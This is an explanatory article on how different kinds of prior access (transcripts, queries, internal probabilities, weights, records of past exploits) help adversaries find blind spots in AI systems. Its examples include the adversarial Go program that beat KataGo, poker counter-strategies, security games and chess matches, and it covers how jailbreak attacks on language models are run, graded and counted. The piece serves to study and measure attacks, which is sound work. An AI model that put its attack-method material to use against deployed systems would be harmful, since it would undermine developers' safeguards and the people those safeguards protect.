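# How much prior access to a model's outputs helps adversaries find its blind spots

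## Blind spots, kinds of access and how to measure their value

An AI system can perform very well on average and still fail badly in particular situations. An opponent who learns to create those situations can beat the system repeatedly. Researchers have studied such failures mostly in game-playing programs, where wins and losses are easy to count, and in language models, where attackers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. How hard it is to find a weakness depends partly on what the attacker has already seen of the system: its past games or conversations, its answers to inputs the attacker chose, or the numbers inside it.

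The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to attack KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays better than any human, yet it loses to human amateurs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to practice and analyze games, but as far as the team knew, nobody had previously exploited the flaw that the attack program found.

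### Blind spots and non-transitivity

A blind spot is a class of situations that an opponent can bring about and in which a system fails badly, although it performs well in general. The system under attack is called the target. A program that plays poorly everywhere has no blind spot in this sense, and a better player needs no special knowledge to beat it. A position that the program misjudges does not count either if no opponent could steer the program into it.

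Non-transitivity separates a blind spot from general weakness. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) write f(A, B) for the payoff to strategy A against strategy B, positive when A wins. A game is transitive if f(A, B) > 0 and f(B, C) > 0 always imply f(A, C) > 0, so that all strategies can be ranked in a single order. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The Go result is also non-transitive: the attack program beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attack program. The result would mean much less if amateurs lost to the attack program, because the program might then just be a better player than KataGo. A copy of KataGo trained for longer could also beat the original, but Wang and colleagues would not count that as an attack.

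Czarnecki and colleagues expected such cycles to be rarer among strong players. They picture a game like Go as a spinning top, with a wide middle where many styles beat one another in circles and a narrow tip where skill decides. Human play fits this picture in *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on Xiangqi (Chinese chess), which drew on more than 10,000 online games and found the most non-transitivity at middling ratings, with less at either end. KataGo fits it badly, because it is far stronger than every human player and still loses to a program that amateurs can beat. Both findings can hold if human games sample only the strategies that people choose to play, and the attack program's strategy is not one of them. Czarnecki and colleagues suggested that cycles may cause more trouble for learning algorithms than for people.

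### Exploitability

Game theory has a number for the worst case. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define the exploitability of a fixed strategy σ as

ε(σ) = v − u(σ, b(σ))

Here v is the value of the game, the average result that perfect play guarantees; b(σ) is the best reply to σ; and u(σ, b(σ)) is what σ earns on average against that reply. In rock-paper-scissors, v = 0. If a player always chooses rock, paper wins every time, so u = −1 and ε = 1. Nobody can exploit a player who picks among the three at random with equal odds, so ε = 0.

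The same team computed exploitability exactly for limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes and about 9 × 10^17 states. A plain search would have taken ten years even at three billion states per second, but regrouping the calculation cut the time to about a day on 72 processors. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in the 2010 computer poker competition, had beaten a rival named Hyperborean by only 3 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game. Rockhopper's exploitability was 300 thousandths, against 135 for Hyperborean, a difference that could not have been inferred from the match results.

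In bigger games, no computer can calculate the best reply. No-limit hold'em, where players may bet any amount, has about 10^160 decision points, and Go has more. Researchers can then only set a lower bound on exploitability, by building an opponent and measuring how much it wins, since the best reply would win at least as much. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built such an opponent that looks just one action ahead. The three best programs in the 2016 competition had finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another. The programs tested against the new opponent, including two of those three, lost several big blinds per hand, while folding every hand would have lost only 0.75.

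Such a bound can also be too low to be useful. A program that calls every bet has a true exploitability of about 50 big blinds per hand, but an opponent that Lisý and Bowling restricted to folding and calling won nothing from it. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a system is sound.

Exploitability also ignores how hard the winning reply is to find. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out that a strong chess program with a single losing line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They proposed also considering how much training an attacker needs. Johanson and colleagues similarly noted that an opponent who did not know a poker program's complete strategy in advance would be unlikely to win as much as their figures showed.

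### The kinds of access

An attacker may know only the rules of the game, the target's complete strategy, or something in between. The table lists these cases roughly from least to most knowledge.

| Access | What the attacker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | General knowledge of the game or task | A first meeting with an unfamiliar engine |
| Transcripts | Records of the target's inputs and outputs that the attacker did not choose | Published games or conversations |
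| Exploit records | Transcripts of successful attacks on the target | Games that KataGo lost to the attack program |
| Queries (black-box) | The ability to send chosen inputs and see the outputs | A public chatbot |
| Gray-box | Queries that also return internal results, such as move or word probabilities, but not the weights | A service that reports how likely each word was |
| Weights (white-box) | The model's parameters, which allow the attacker to compute gradients (how each small change to an input shifts the output) and to alter the model | A downloaded open-weight model |

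Attackers can also develop attacks on a model other than the target, in the hope that the attacks transfer, meaning that they also work on the target. They can use a stand-in model that they are able to inspect, or past versions of the target if the developer has released them, as KataGo's has.

Papers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classes word probabilities as grey-box access, whereas *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes attacks that use them as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes a deployed system's logs as grey-box, and its black-box category covers inputs and outputs regardless of who chose the inputs. Casper and colleagues also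 add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data and the results of a developer's internal tests. Readers cannot tell from the label "black-box attack" alone whether the attacker read old logs or sent ten thousand queries.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains the usual order of access types by how close each brings its holder to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving resources aside. Some types include others. Anyone with the weights can run the model, and so also has gray-box and query access, and anyone with query access can produce ordinary transcripts at will. Exploit records don't fit this order, because they bring nobody much closer to rebuilding the target but contain the result of a search that somebody else has already done. If a flaw never comes up in ordinary play, one exploit record can be more useful than a million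 ordinary games. Wang and colleagues report that a Go expert on the team that built the attack program learned the attack from its game records and then, without a program's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

The ranking of the other kinds of access can change too. Timbers and colleagues let a learning program consult a chess engine's move probabilities, which is gray-box access, and it still found no way to beat the more fully trained versions, probably because it never won a game to learn from. Richer access also doesn't help an attacker whose method ignores it. In *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), Kaneko and Baldwin attacked language models with simple rewordings that ignored earlier replies, and access to word probabilities did not reduce the number of queries needed. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) showed that an attacker of image classifiers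 can achieve more with a stand-in model and a few queries than with more queries and no stand-in. Access to past versions can mislead an attacker. An attack that Wang and colleagues trained against an early KataGo network worked poorly on later ones.

### Measuring what access is worth

Let S(a, b) be the best success rate that any attacker can reach with access a and budget b, where the budget may count queries, computing time or hours of work. We can compare a more limited kind of access, a₁, with a fuller one, a₂, in two ways. The gain at equal budget is S(a₂, b) − S(a₁, b). The saving at equal success is the smallest budget that reaches a chosen success rate under a₁ minus the smallest budget that reaches it under a₂. Exploitability corresponds to the value of S with full knowledge and an unlimited budget.

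Suppose that the best attackers of an imaginary game engine win the following shares of their games, given different amounts of computing time:

| Access | 1 day | 10 days | 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transcripts | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Queries | 5% | 20% | 95% |
| One exploit record | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With ten days of computing, an attacker wins 20% of games with queries and 5% with transcripts, so queries are worth 15 percentage points more. With a hundred days, they are worth 75 points more. We can also measure the difference in time. An attacker who wants to win one game in five needs a hundred days with transcripts and ten with queries, so queries save ninety days. The exploit record is by far the most useful of the three when computing time is short, but queries overtake it at a hundred days, so we can't rank the three with a single number.

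*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) defines a version of this measure. It treats black-box and white-box access to a classifier as two ends of one scale, measured in queries. "Query complexity" is the smallest number of queries an attacker needs to cause at least half the errors that full knowledge of the classifier would allow, with 99% probability over the random draw of training data. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learning method, lacking only the training examples, so the number of queries measures only the attacker's need for information. Głuch and Urbanke proved that, on one artificial task, the query complexity of a method that gives each new point the label of its nearest training example grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples.

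Kaneko and Baldwin measured how many queries attacks on language models needed to reach the same level of success with different kinds of access. The attacks needed about a thousand queries when only the answers were visible, about a hundred when word probabilities were visible as well, and a few dozen with the model's full written reasoning.

### What distorts comparisons

S is a maximum over all possible attackers, so experiments can only give a lower bound on it, as with exploitability. The difference between two lower bounds doesn't bound the true difference in either direction. If a study reports 30% success with transcripts and 90% with queries, queries may add 60 points, or only 10 if a more skilful attacker could have reached 80% with the transcripts. Most published comparisons have this problem, because research teams usually put more work into the attack they are proposing than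 into the one they compare it with.

Differences in computing power also make it hard to measure the value of access. Wang and colleagues used about 2,200 GPU-days to train their main attack program, about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A hobbyist with the same access and one such GPU would have needed about six years.

The value of prior access also depends on whether the target is frozen, meaning that it does not change between the attacker's preparation and the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a version of KataGo whose developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The original attack program never beat this version, but after more training against it, the program won up to 92% of its games. An update can make exploit records and old copies of a model lose their value, but an attacker who can still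 query the target can search for weaknesses again.

Grading causes the most trouble in jailbreak research. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, on which an attack works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study that reported rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another on the same model. The first method in effect had 392 tries at each request and needed only one to work, while the second had a single try. If each try had a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries would be 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. They also sent each harmful request 50 times to a smaller version of the same model, unaltered and without any jailbreak technique, at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success.

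The grader, often another language model, also makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed on each of two models, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader's mix of missed successes and wrongly passed failures differs between the models. Success can be misjudged in games too. Timbers and colleagues trained a program that beat a strong Go engine under the scoring rule that most Go software uses, but human players would have removed the dead stones before scoring and given the engine the win.

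Small samples add another source of error, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines for rare failures. If all fifty attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker would expect more than fifty successes in a thousand attempts.

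## What ordinary records of behaviour reveal

Transcripts are often the easiest kind of access to get. Go servers keep records of the games that engines play, and users post their conversations with chatbots. These records show how a model behaves in common situations, but blind spots tend to lie in rare ones, so even a very large archive may not contain an example of one.

### Coverage

Let p be the chance that a particular failure occurs in an ordinary game. If the games are independent of one another, the chance that n of them include at least one failure is

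1 − (1 − p)^n

If the failure appears in one in a million ordinary games (p = 10^-6), an archive of 100,000 games includes it with probability 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^100,000, or about 9.5%. Suppose an attacker can play against the target and steer the game toward odd positions, raising the chance of hitting the failure to one in 1,000 per try. The attacker then finds it within 5,000 tries with probability 1 − (1 − 10^-3)^5,000, or about 99.3%. Someone reading transcripts would need about five million games to have the same chance.

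In this example, steering makes the failure 1,000 times as likely, so one steered try is as useful as 1,000 transcripts. Steering does not always help this much. An attacker who plays ordinary games against the target does no better than someone who reads records of such games, and an attacker who moves at random may never get near the failure. Choosing the inputs helps when the attacker has some idea of where to look, or can tell from the target's replies which tries came close.

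For the same reason, an archive with few or no failures is weak evidence of safety. It can show that failures are rare in ordinary play, but not how often an attacker could cause them by steering play.

Real archives usually cover less than their size suggests, since players repeat popular openings and users ask similar questions. An engine's public games can also miss the same positions as its training. Wang and colleagues note that self-play, in which an engine learns by playing against itself, tends to uncover easily found exploits, so the engine learns to resist them. The remaining flaws are more likely to involve positions that rarely came up in training. If human opponents rarely reach those positions either, the flaws won't appear in the archive, which may be why KataGo's years of public games exposed so little.

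### Recognising a failure

A reader also has to notice the failure when it appears. If each game contains the failure with probability p and the reader recognises it with probability r, the chance of finding it in n games falls to 1 − (1 − rp)^n. When p is one in a million, three million games have a 95% chance of including the failure at least once, but a reader who notices only one failure in ten has a 26% chance of finding it.

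False alarms make the search even harder. A screening program that wrongly flags one normal game in 1,000 would flag about 100 normal games in an archive of 100,000, where the expected number of real failures is 0.1.

A blind spot can go unnoticed in the record of a game that the engine wins. If the engine misjudges a position that arose by accident, an opponent who doesn't know about the weakness will probably not punish the mistake, and the record will look like any other win. The engine's own estimates may not reveal the mistake either. In the games that KataGo lost to the attack program, Wang and colleagues found that it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the decisive capture. The attack program's estimates changed much more gradually, but it had trained on games against KataGo, and a reader of ordinary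 records would have no such program. Similarly, a chatbot's wrong answer on an obscure subject looks right to a reader who doesn't know the subject.

In poker, luck hides weaknesses. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, put the standard deviation of a single game of limit Texas hold'em at about 6,000 thousandths of a bet. Suppose that a player has a weakness that costs one whole bet but comes up only once in a hundred games, so the average loss is 10 thousandths of a bet per game. To distinguish that loss from chance with 95% confidence, an observer who looks only at winnings needs about

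n ≈ (1.96 × 6,000 / 10)² ≈ 1.4 million games

Individual decisions carry more information than winnings do, and poker researchers have used them to work out how a program plays.

### Counter-strategies from observed poker hands

Besides checking the records for failures directly, an observer can use them to build a model of the target, then have a computer search for a strategy that beats the model. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tried this on seven programs that played limit hold'em poker.

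They first grouped similar hands, which shrank the game to about 6 × 10^9 states. For each group of situations, they counted how often the target folded, called or raised, and used these frequencies as the model. For instance, if the target had raised 30 of the 40 times it faced a situation, the model would raise there 75% of the time. Where they had never seen the target act, they assumed it would call. They then computed the best reply to the model. They typically used five million hands for each target, although one million still gave reasonable results.

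The replies beat all seven programs they were built for. One of them, PsOpti4, had previously lost at most 75 thousandths of a small bet (the fixed bet size in the first two rounds) per hand to any known opponent, and it lost 137 thousandths to the new reply. Against another program, A60, a player that approximated perfect play without using any records won only 93 thousandths per hand, while the reply based on observed hands won 2,170, almost three times what a player loses by folding every hand. The model thus exposed a large weakness in A60 that a strong, conventional opponent barely exploited.

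The same replies did badly against programs they weren't built for. All six replies built for other programs lost to A60, even though A60 was weak. Replies did worse even against a close relative of their target. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run, but the reply built for S1399 won about 30% less against S1239 than the reply built for S1239 did. An attacker with records of an old version of a system could lose a similar share of the benefit after a minor update.

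To make the replies safer, the team had a computer solve a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model in a fraction w of hands and may play any way in the rest. The solution is the best reply to the model when w = 1 and perfect play, which ignores the model, when w = 0. The team chose values in between so that no opponent could win more than about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the resulting "robust" replies, as measured in the simplified game. The table gives the winnings of each kind of player in the same unit.

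| Target | Best reply to the model | Robust reply | Near-perfect play without records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 |

The robust replies gave up most of the winnings against A60 and A80, but they still won more from every target than near-perfect play did. They also performed much better against programs they were not built for.

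The hands observed in these results were unusual, so the results overstate how well watching ordinary play works. Johanson and colleagues got the best models by having the target play against a simple program that called and raised at random, with equal probability, which took the target through a wide range of betting sequences. They needed considerably more hands when they watched the target play against itself or against near-perfect opponents, which is closer to what a public archive would contain. Choosing the target's opponent is a form of query access, so an attacker who has only transcripts would need more than five million hands.

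### The cost of trusting limited data

Johanson and Bowling later tested the robust replies with fewer observations and with more ordinary ones. Their target was an overly aggressive program with small weaknesses. An opponent that grouped hands in the same way could win at most 0.028 bets per game from it. The observers saw both players' cards in every game, an advantage real opponents lack because, under the normal rules, a player who folds never shows their cards.

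With fewer than 100,000 observed games, the replies became worse as the researchers put more trust in the model, winning less from the real program and becoming easier for other opponents to beat. With so few records, an attacker would have done better to ignore them and approximate perfect play. A million games were enough to produce useful replies, but too much trust still made them do markedly worse against the real program, even as they won more and more against the model.

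The million games in that test came from matches against a random opponent that never folded, so the target reached every part of the game that its own choices allowed. When the researchers instead used a million games that the target had played against itself, they found the records "of no use" to the method. In self-play, the target never entered many of the situations that an attacker could bring about. In those situations, the model of the target contained only the default guess that it would call, and a reply designed to exploit that guess could fail against the real program.

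Johanson and Bowling then changed the method so that its trust in the model varied from one situation to another. In one version, after n observations of a situation, the opponent in the modified game must follow the model there with probability

c × n / (n + 1)

where c is the maximum level of trust. If c = 1, the probability is 0 with no observations, one half after a single observation and 90% after nine. This replaces the default guess with caution, since the method assumes the worst about the opponent wherever it has no data. A cruder version dropped the guess but trusted the model fully after one observation, and it still did badly. Small samples were therefore a problem in their own right.

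The more gradual versions avoided most of the damage. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, they won very little extra but became only slightly easier to beat. They could even use the self-play records, although games against the random opponent were more useful.

Ordinary records can help a careful attacker, but the caution that makes them safe to use also prevents the method from finding blind spots outside them. Where the method has no observations, it plans for an opponent that plays as well as possible, which gives the attacker no reason to steer the game there in search of a mistake.

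### Security games

Observation is much more effective against patrols and guards. *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) studied "security games", a type of model that the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service have used to plan their deployments. A defender assigns m guards at random, according to fixed probabilities, and each guard can protect up to d sites at a time. An attacker watches k deployments and then attacks whichever site looks best, given its value and how often a guard was there.

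Defenders usually plan for an attacker who knows the probabilities exactly. If the attacker has only k observations, a defender might do better with a plan that takes advantage of the attacker's ignorance. Blum and colleagues proved that the improvement is small when k is large. With payoffs scaled to run from −1 to 1, and with every gain for one side an equal loss for the other, it is at most

2√(ln(mdk + 1) / k) + 2 / (mdk + 1)

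The proof also shows that if the defender uses the usual plan, an attacker who learns the exact probabilities can expect to gain at most this amount over one who has only k observations.

The total number of sites does not appear in the formula because, in k deployments, an attacker can see guards at no more than mdk different sites. At least one of the mdk + 1 most valuable sites must then look unguarded, so the attacker has no reason to choose a site outside that group. For each site in the group, the share of deployments with a guard present approaches the true probability as k grows, and the chance that it falls short by more than ε is at most e^(−2ε²k).

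For ten guards who protect one site each, the formula gives a difference of at most 0.53 after 100 observations, 0.19 after 1,000 and 0.07 after 10,000, on a scale where the worst and best outcomes are 2 apart. Blum and colleagues also showed that the formula's dependence on k is close to the best possible, because in some games the defender gains an amount proportional to 1/√k.

The theorem assumes that the defender keeps the same probabilities throughout, that each observation reveals where all the guards are, that the attacker takes the observed frequencies at face value, and that the two sides have exactly opposed interests. In one counterexample without that last condition, the attacker cares equally about two sites but the defender cares more about one. By guarding that site slightly more, the defender can steer a well-informed attacker toward the other. The gain stays close to half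 a point even when the attacker has a great many observations.

### Small tables and neural networks

An observer can learn the defender's strategy in these games by watching, because the whole strategy is a short table of probabilities and every deployment is a new draw from it. If a guard stands at a door half the time, an observer who checks 1,000 times will estimate that probability to within five percentage points about 99% of the time. The observer doesn't have to provoke the guards to learn this, and knowing the exact probabilities would add little.

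A complete table of a Go-playing neural network's behaviour would need a row for every position, and Go has about 10^172 positions. One game fills in at most a few hundred rows, and the opponent's moves help determine which ones. More games against similar opponents mainly improve the estimates for rows the observer has already seen. Even if the network always responds to a given position in the same way, the observer may never see the position where it fails.

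Blum and colleagues constructed a security game with a similar problem, in which the guards can protect far more sites than the attacker has observations. If the attacker makes k observations, the defender rotates among 2k patrol patterns, chosen so that each important site is guarded in half of them. After any k observations, there is at least one important site that the attacker has never seen guarded. The attacker goes there and meets a guard half the time. For ten observations, the guards must be able to cover more than 92,000 sites between them, which is unrealistic for an airport but tiny compared with the number of positions in Go.

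Unlike a lookup table, a network uses the same weights in every position, so its moves in familiar positions carry some information about what it would do in unfamiliar ones. An attacker can try to use this by training a second network to imitate the target, much as attackers of language models can train a stand-in on the model's outputs.

### Attacking by imitation

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) tested imitation in four contests between simulated robots, including sumo wrestling and a penalty-kick game. Earlier attack programs learned directly from their results against a frozen target. Bui and colleagues argued that what such a program learns from past games may not apply to target behaviour it has not explored. They added an imitator, a network that learns to copy the target from its games against the attack program. At each step, the imitator predicts the target's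 next action, and the attack program receives this prediction along with its view of the game. In the main version, the imitator also learns to play well against the attack program, which gives it something to learn from early in training, when it has seen little of the target.

The researchers tested each attack program over 1,000 games. Their program won 89% of penalty-kick games, compared with 80% for the best earlier method, and 72% of sumo games between humanoid robots, compared with 36%. The imitator made no real difference in a game where one robot tries to get past another (67% compared with 68%). In sumo between four-legged robots, both methods won at most 3% of games because the target could easily force a draw.

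Bui and colleagues also hid the target from the attack program but let it keep the imitator's predictions. In humanoid sumo, the program still won 66% of its games, while the best earlier program won only 1% with the target hidden. The attack program had evidently come to rely on the imitator's predictions.

The experiment shows that imitation can make the games an attacker plays more useful, but not that an attacker could manage with transcripts alone. The imitator was trained on the target's games against the attack program, so its training data included the target's responses to new tactics as the program tried them. A fixed archive would not have included those responses.

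Training took 35 million time steps, each a single moment of simulated movement. Wang and colleagues considered attacking KataGo with an imitator trained from scratch, and expected it to need even more data because Go is more complex. At roughly 200 moves per game, 35 million moves would be 175,000 games of Go.

A theorem in Bui and colleagues' paper bears on whether a larger archive would solve the problem. It applies to an imitator that trains on the target's play against one opponent and then predicts the target's play against another. The limit on how much worse this imitator does than one trained on play against the second opponent grows with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between the two opponents' move probabilities. An imitator trained on ordinary games therefore has the weakest guarantee when the attacker plays very differently from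 ordinary opponents, as the attack program that beat KataGo did.

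## Chess matches played with and without the machine's games

Chess players beat strong computers for years with very few of the machines' games to study, because most programs shared the same weaknesses. In "anti-computer chess", a player chooses moves that lead to positions programs misjudge, even if other moves would work better against a person. The approach mattered most in the 1990s and early 2000s, when the best programs and the best players were close in strength. In the matches of those years, the human side's access ranged from almost nothing to a copy of the program.

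### How chess programs went wrong

A chess program of that period looked ahead through possible moves and replies to a limited depth, measured in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. It scored each position it reached with an evaluation function, which added up the value of the pieces and many smaller features, such as king safety. The program then chose the move with the best score, assuming its opponent would also find the best replies.

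A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a search of d plies (single moves by either player) covers about 35^d lines of play. Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot affect the choice, and at best it cuts the number to about 35^(d/2). Each extra ply then multiplies the work by √35, or about six, so a computer that is twice as fast searches only about 0.4 plies deeper in the same time. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the machine that IBM built to play the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In three minutes the machine searched every line to an average depth of about 12 plies, and it followed selected lines further.

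If such a program searches 12 plies and will lose a piece on the 14th, the search misses the loss. The program may also give up pawns or make pointless threats because these moves push a loss past the last ply it searches. Programmers call this the horizon effect. They reduce it by continuing the search beyond the normal limit while captures are possible. That fixes many short tactical errors, but it does little about slow plans in which neither side captures anything for ten moves.

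*Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) lists the weaknesses that players found in programs. In a closed position, locked pawns keep the two armies apart, and a player may spend many moves rearranging pieces before opening the position at the right moment. The benefit often lies beyond the depth of the program's search, so the program has to rely on its evaluation function to judge the arrangement. Most programs also accepted an offered pawn even if taking it wrecked their pawn structure or exposed their king. Programs misjudged permanent features of a position too. For example, a black bishop on h8 may never get out if White has pawns on f6, g5 and h4, but a program could still count it as a useful piece.

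A player could steer toward these positions by choosing openings that lock the center, or by leaving well-known lines early so that the program ran out of stored moves. Players could also wait, as David Levy did in his 1984 match against the program Cray Blitz. He described his strategy as "do nothing but do it very well". Programs often made aggressive moves that the position didn't call for, and the resulting small weaknesses added up.

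None of this required records of the particular program, because knowledge of other programs was enough if the new one had the same faults. Several local players at the Aegon tournaments in The Hague, where every game paired a person with a computer, prided themselves on anti-computer play. In 1988, 16 people beat 16 programs there by 53 points to 43. The result doesn't show how much the anti-computer strategies helped, since nobody compared them with ordinary play by equally strong players.

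### Four matches compared

Four matches allow a rough comparison of different kinds of access. The scores give the human's points first.

| Match | What the player had seen | Was the program frozen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1996 | No tournament games by the full machine beforehand, then each game as he played it | Partly: fixed chips, but adjustable software and settings | 4–2 |
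| Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1997 | Six games against the 1996 machine | No: IBM had rebuilt it | 2½–3½ |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2002 | An advance copy | Mostly: limited changes to its openings between games | 4–4 |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2006 | The match version, about eight weeks ahead | Mostly: bug fixes and limited changes to its openings | 2–4 |

Three other matches are harder to interpret. In 2003 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with X3D Fritz. Anyone could buy and study closely related versions of both programs. In 2005 the English grandmaster Michael Adams lost ½–5½ to Hydra, a machine with special hardware that was not for sale. Adams had less access than Kasparov, but he was also a weaker player facing a stronger opponent, so the results can't show how much the access mattered.

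### Kasparov against Deep Blue

Kasparov had little to study before the 1996 match. The full machine only ever played six games under tournament conditions, all against him. An earlier prototype had appeared in public events from 1991 to 1995, and a small version with 24 chess chips instead of 216 had played three grandmasters.

Kasparov lost the first game to Deep Blue. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that he then studied the program's play, identified weaknesses, won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two. The score was level after four games, so he won the last two. One would expect this pattern if he was learning, and observers thought his lead would have grown in a longer match.

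Kasparov had something closer to query access than to transcripts, because he chose the moves that Deep Blue had to answer. If he suspected that it misjudged a type of position, he could try to reach one in the next game. But he could make only a few such tests, and each risked a point in the match.

IBM had the same six games and used them to improve the machine. Campbell and his colleagues redesigned the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. Some of the new features addressed problems found in the Kasparov match and in test games against grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The team considered the search good enough and spent most of its time on evaluation, the part that anti-computer players had learned to exploit. The team also more than doubled the number of chips, to 480.

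The Deep Blue team worked in secret, although a small version of the machine toured the United States and played exhibition games. The team had far better records of Kasparov than he had of Deep Blue, since anyone could buy CDs with hundreds of thousands of grandmaster games.

For the 1997 match, Kasparov prepared what he called conventional anti-computer strategy, which was to avoid early fights, play slowly, and wait for the machine to make positional mistakes. He later admitted that it had worked perfectly in game 1 but not in any later game. In game 1, he gave up a rook for a less valuable piece and a pawn, and eventually won the endgame with his remaining pawns.

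In game 2 Kasparov again aimed for a closed position. Deep Blue could have won material with a queen move, but that would have given Kasparov a good position. After about 15 minutes, five times its usual thinking time, it chose a quiet bishop move that kept its gains without giving him that position. Kasparov found the choice so unlike a computer's that he suggested people might be choosing the moves. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that Deep Blue searched deeply enough to cover the relevant lines, so ordinary calculation could account for the move.

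Kasparov resigned that game in a position he could have drawn by checking the king repeatedly. The draw lay slightly deeper than Deep Blue had searched. The machine therefore still had a limit on how far ahead it could search, but Kasparov could not tell what that limit was.

He drew the next three games, although he missed at least one win in game 4 and many experts expected him to win game 5. In game 6 he made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves.

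Schaeffer and Plaat blame Kasparov's defeat partly on his preparation. He had refused to believe that Deep Blue could play much better than commercial chess programs, so he had in effect used those programs as a stand-in, and his attack worked poorly against Deep Blue itself. The attack also put him at a disadvantage, because it involved openings that he rarely played. The poker programs in Johanson and colleagues' experiments had a similar problem when they used a strategy built for one opponent against another.

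After his loss, Kasparov challenged IBM to a ten-game rematch, which IBM never played. He asked to see in advance the logs of ten games that Deep Blue would play against another computer or a neutral player, with his representative present. He also complained that he still had not received all the printouts he had requested of the machine's calculations.

Ten games would very likely have revealed a fault that appears in one game in five, but probably not one that appears in one game in a hundred. Kasparov might therefore have learned from the logs that Deep Blue now handled closed positions well, which would have saved him from playing unfamiliar openings for no benefit.

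### Kramnik against Deep Fritz

Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, got much more access. The terms of his first match against Deep Fritz, a version of a commercial program from ChessBase, gave him a copy beforehand.

Accounts differ on whether Kramnik had the program for weeks or for months before the match. Laight (2001), in *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions*, reposted the organisers' answers to critics of the match terms. The organisers had sent a copy in early August 2001 to Kramnik's assistant Miguel Illescas, who had helped test Deep Blue in 1997, and planned to send the final version that September. They postponed the match twice after the attacks of 11 September, and it began on 4 October 2002. Kramnik's team therefore had some version of the program for about 14 months. ChessBase could have updated the program during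 the delay, so the 2001 terms do not establish when Kramnik received the version he played.

Unlike a collection of games, a copy of the program lets a player repeat an opening against it dozens of times, take back moves, and find the exact point where its play goes wrong. A fast tournament computer is not a serious obstacle to this preparation. The organisers pointed out that Kramnik could imitate one by giving a slower machine more time for each move.

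Critics worried that he would find winning games at home and repeat them in the match. The organisers replied that this might work once. The Fritz team could switch to another line in the program's opening book, its store of prepared moves, and could add up to ten plies of new opening moves after each game.

The 2006 terms also made it harder to replay memorised games. Fritz's team did not have to reveal exactly how much memory it set aside for positions the program had already examined, and changing that amount makes the choice of moves slightly unpredictable. If a program repeated its earlier choice 95% of the time on each of 40 moves, a memorised game would stay on course to the end with probability 0.95^40, or about 13%. This variation gives much less protection to a program that misjudges a whole class of positions, because the player can reach another position of the same kind.

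Kramnik seemed to be doing this in the first half of the 2002 match. Kohlmeyer (2022), who reported on the match from Bahrain, recalls in *20 years ago* that Kramnik won two of the first four games and drew the others. Frans Morsch, one of Fritz's developers, complained that the games had "invariably" reached positions that Kramnik wanted. The players repeatedly exchanged queens, the most powerful pieces, early in the game.

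Morsch's complaint is better evidence than the 3–1 score that access helped. A strong player can win two games for many reasons, but someone who had practised against the program would be expected to reach favorable positions repeatedly. But Kramnik was also an expert at steering games against people, and he might have reached similar positions using only published games and general anti-computer strategy.

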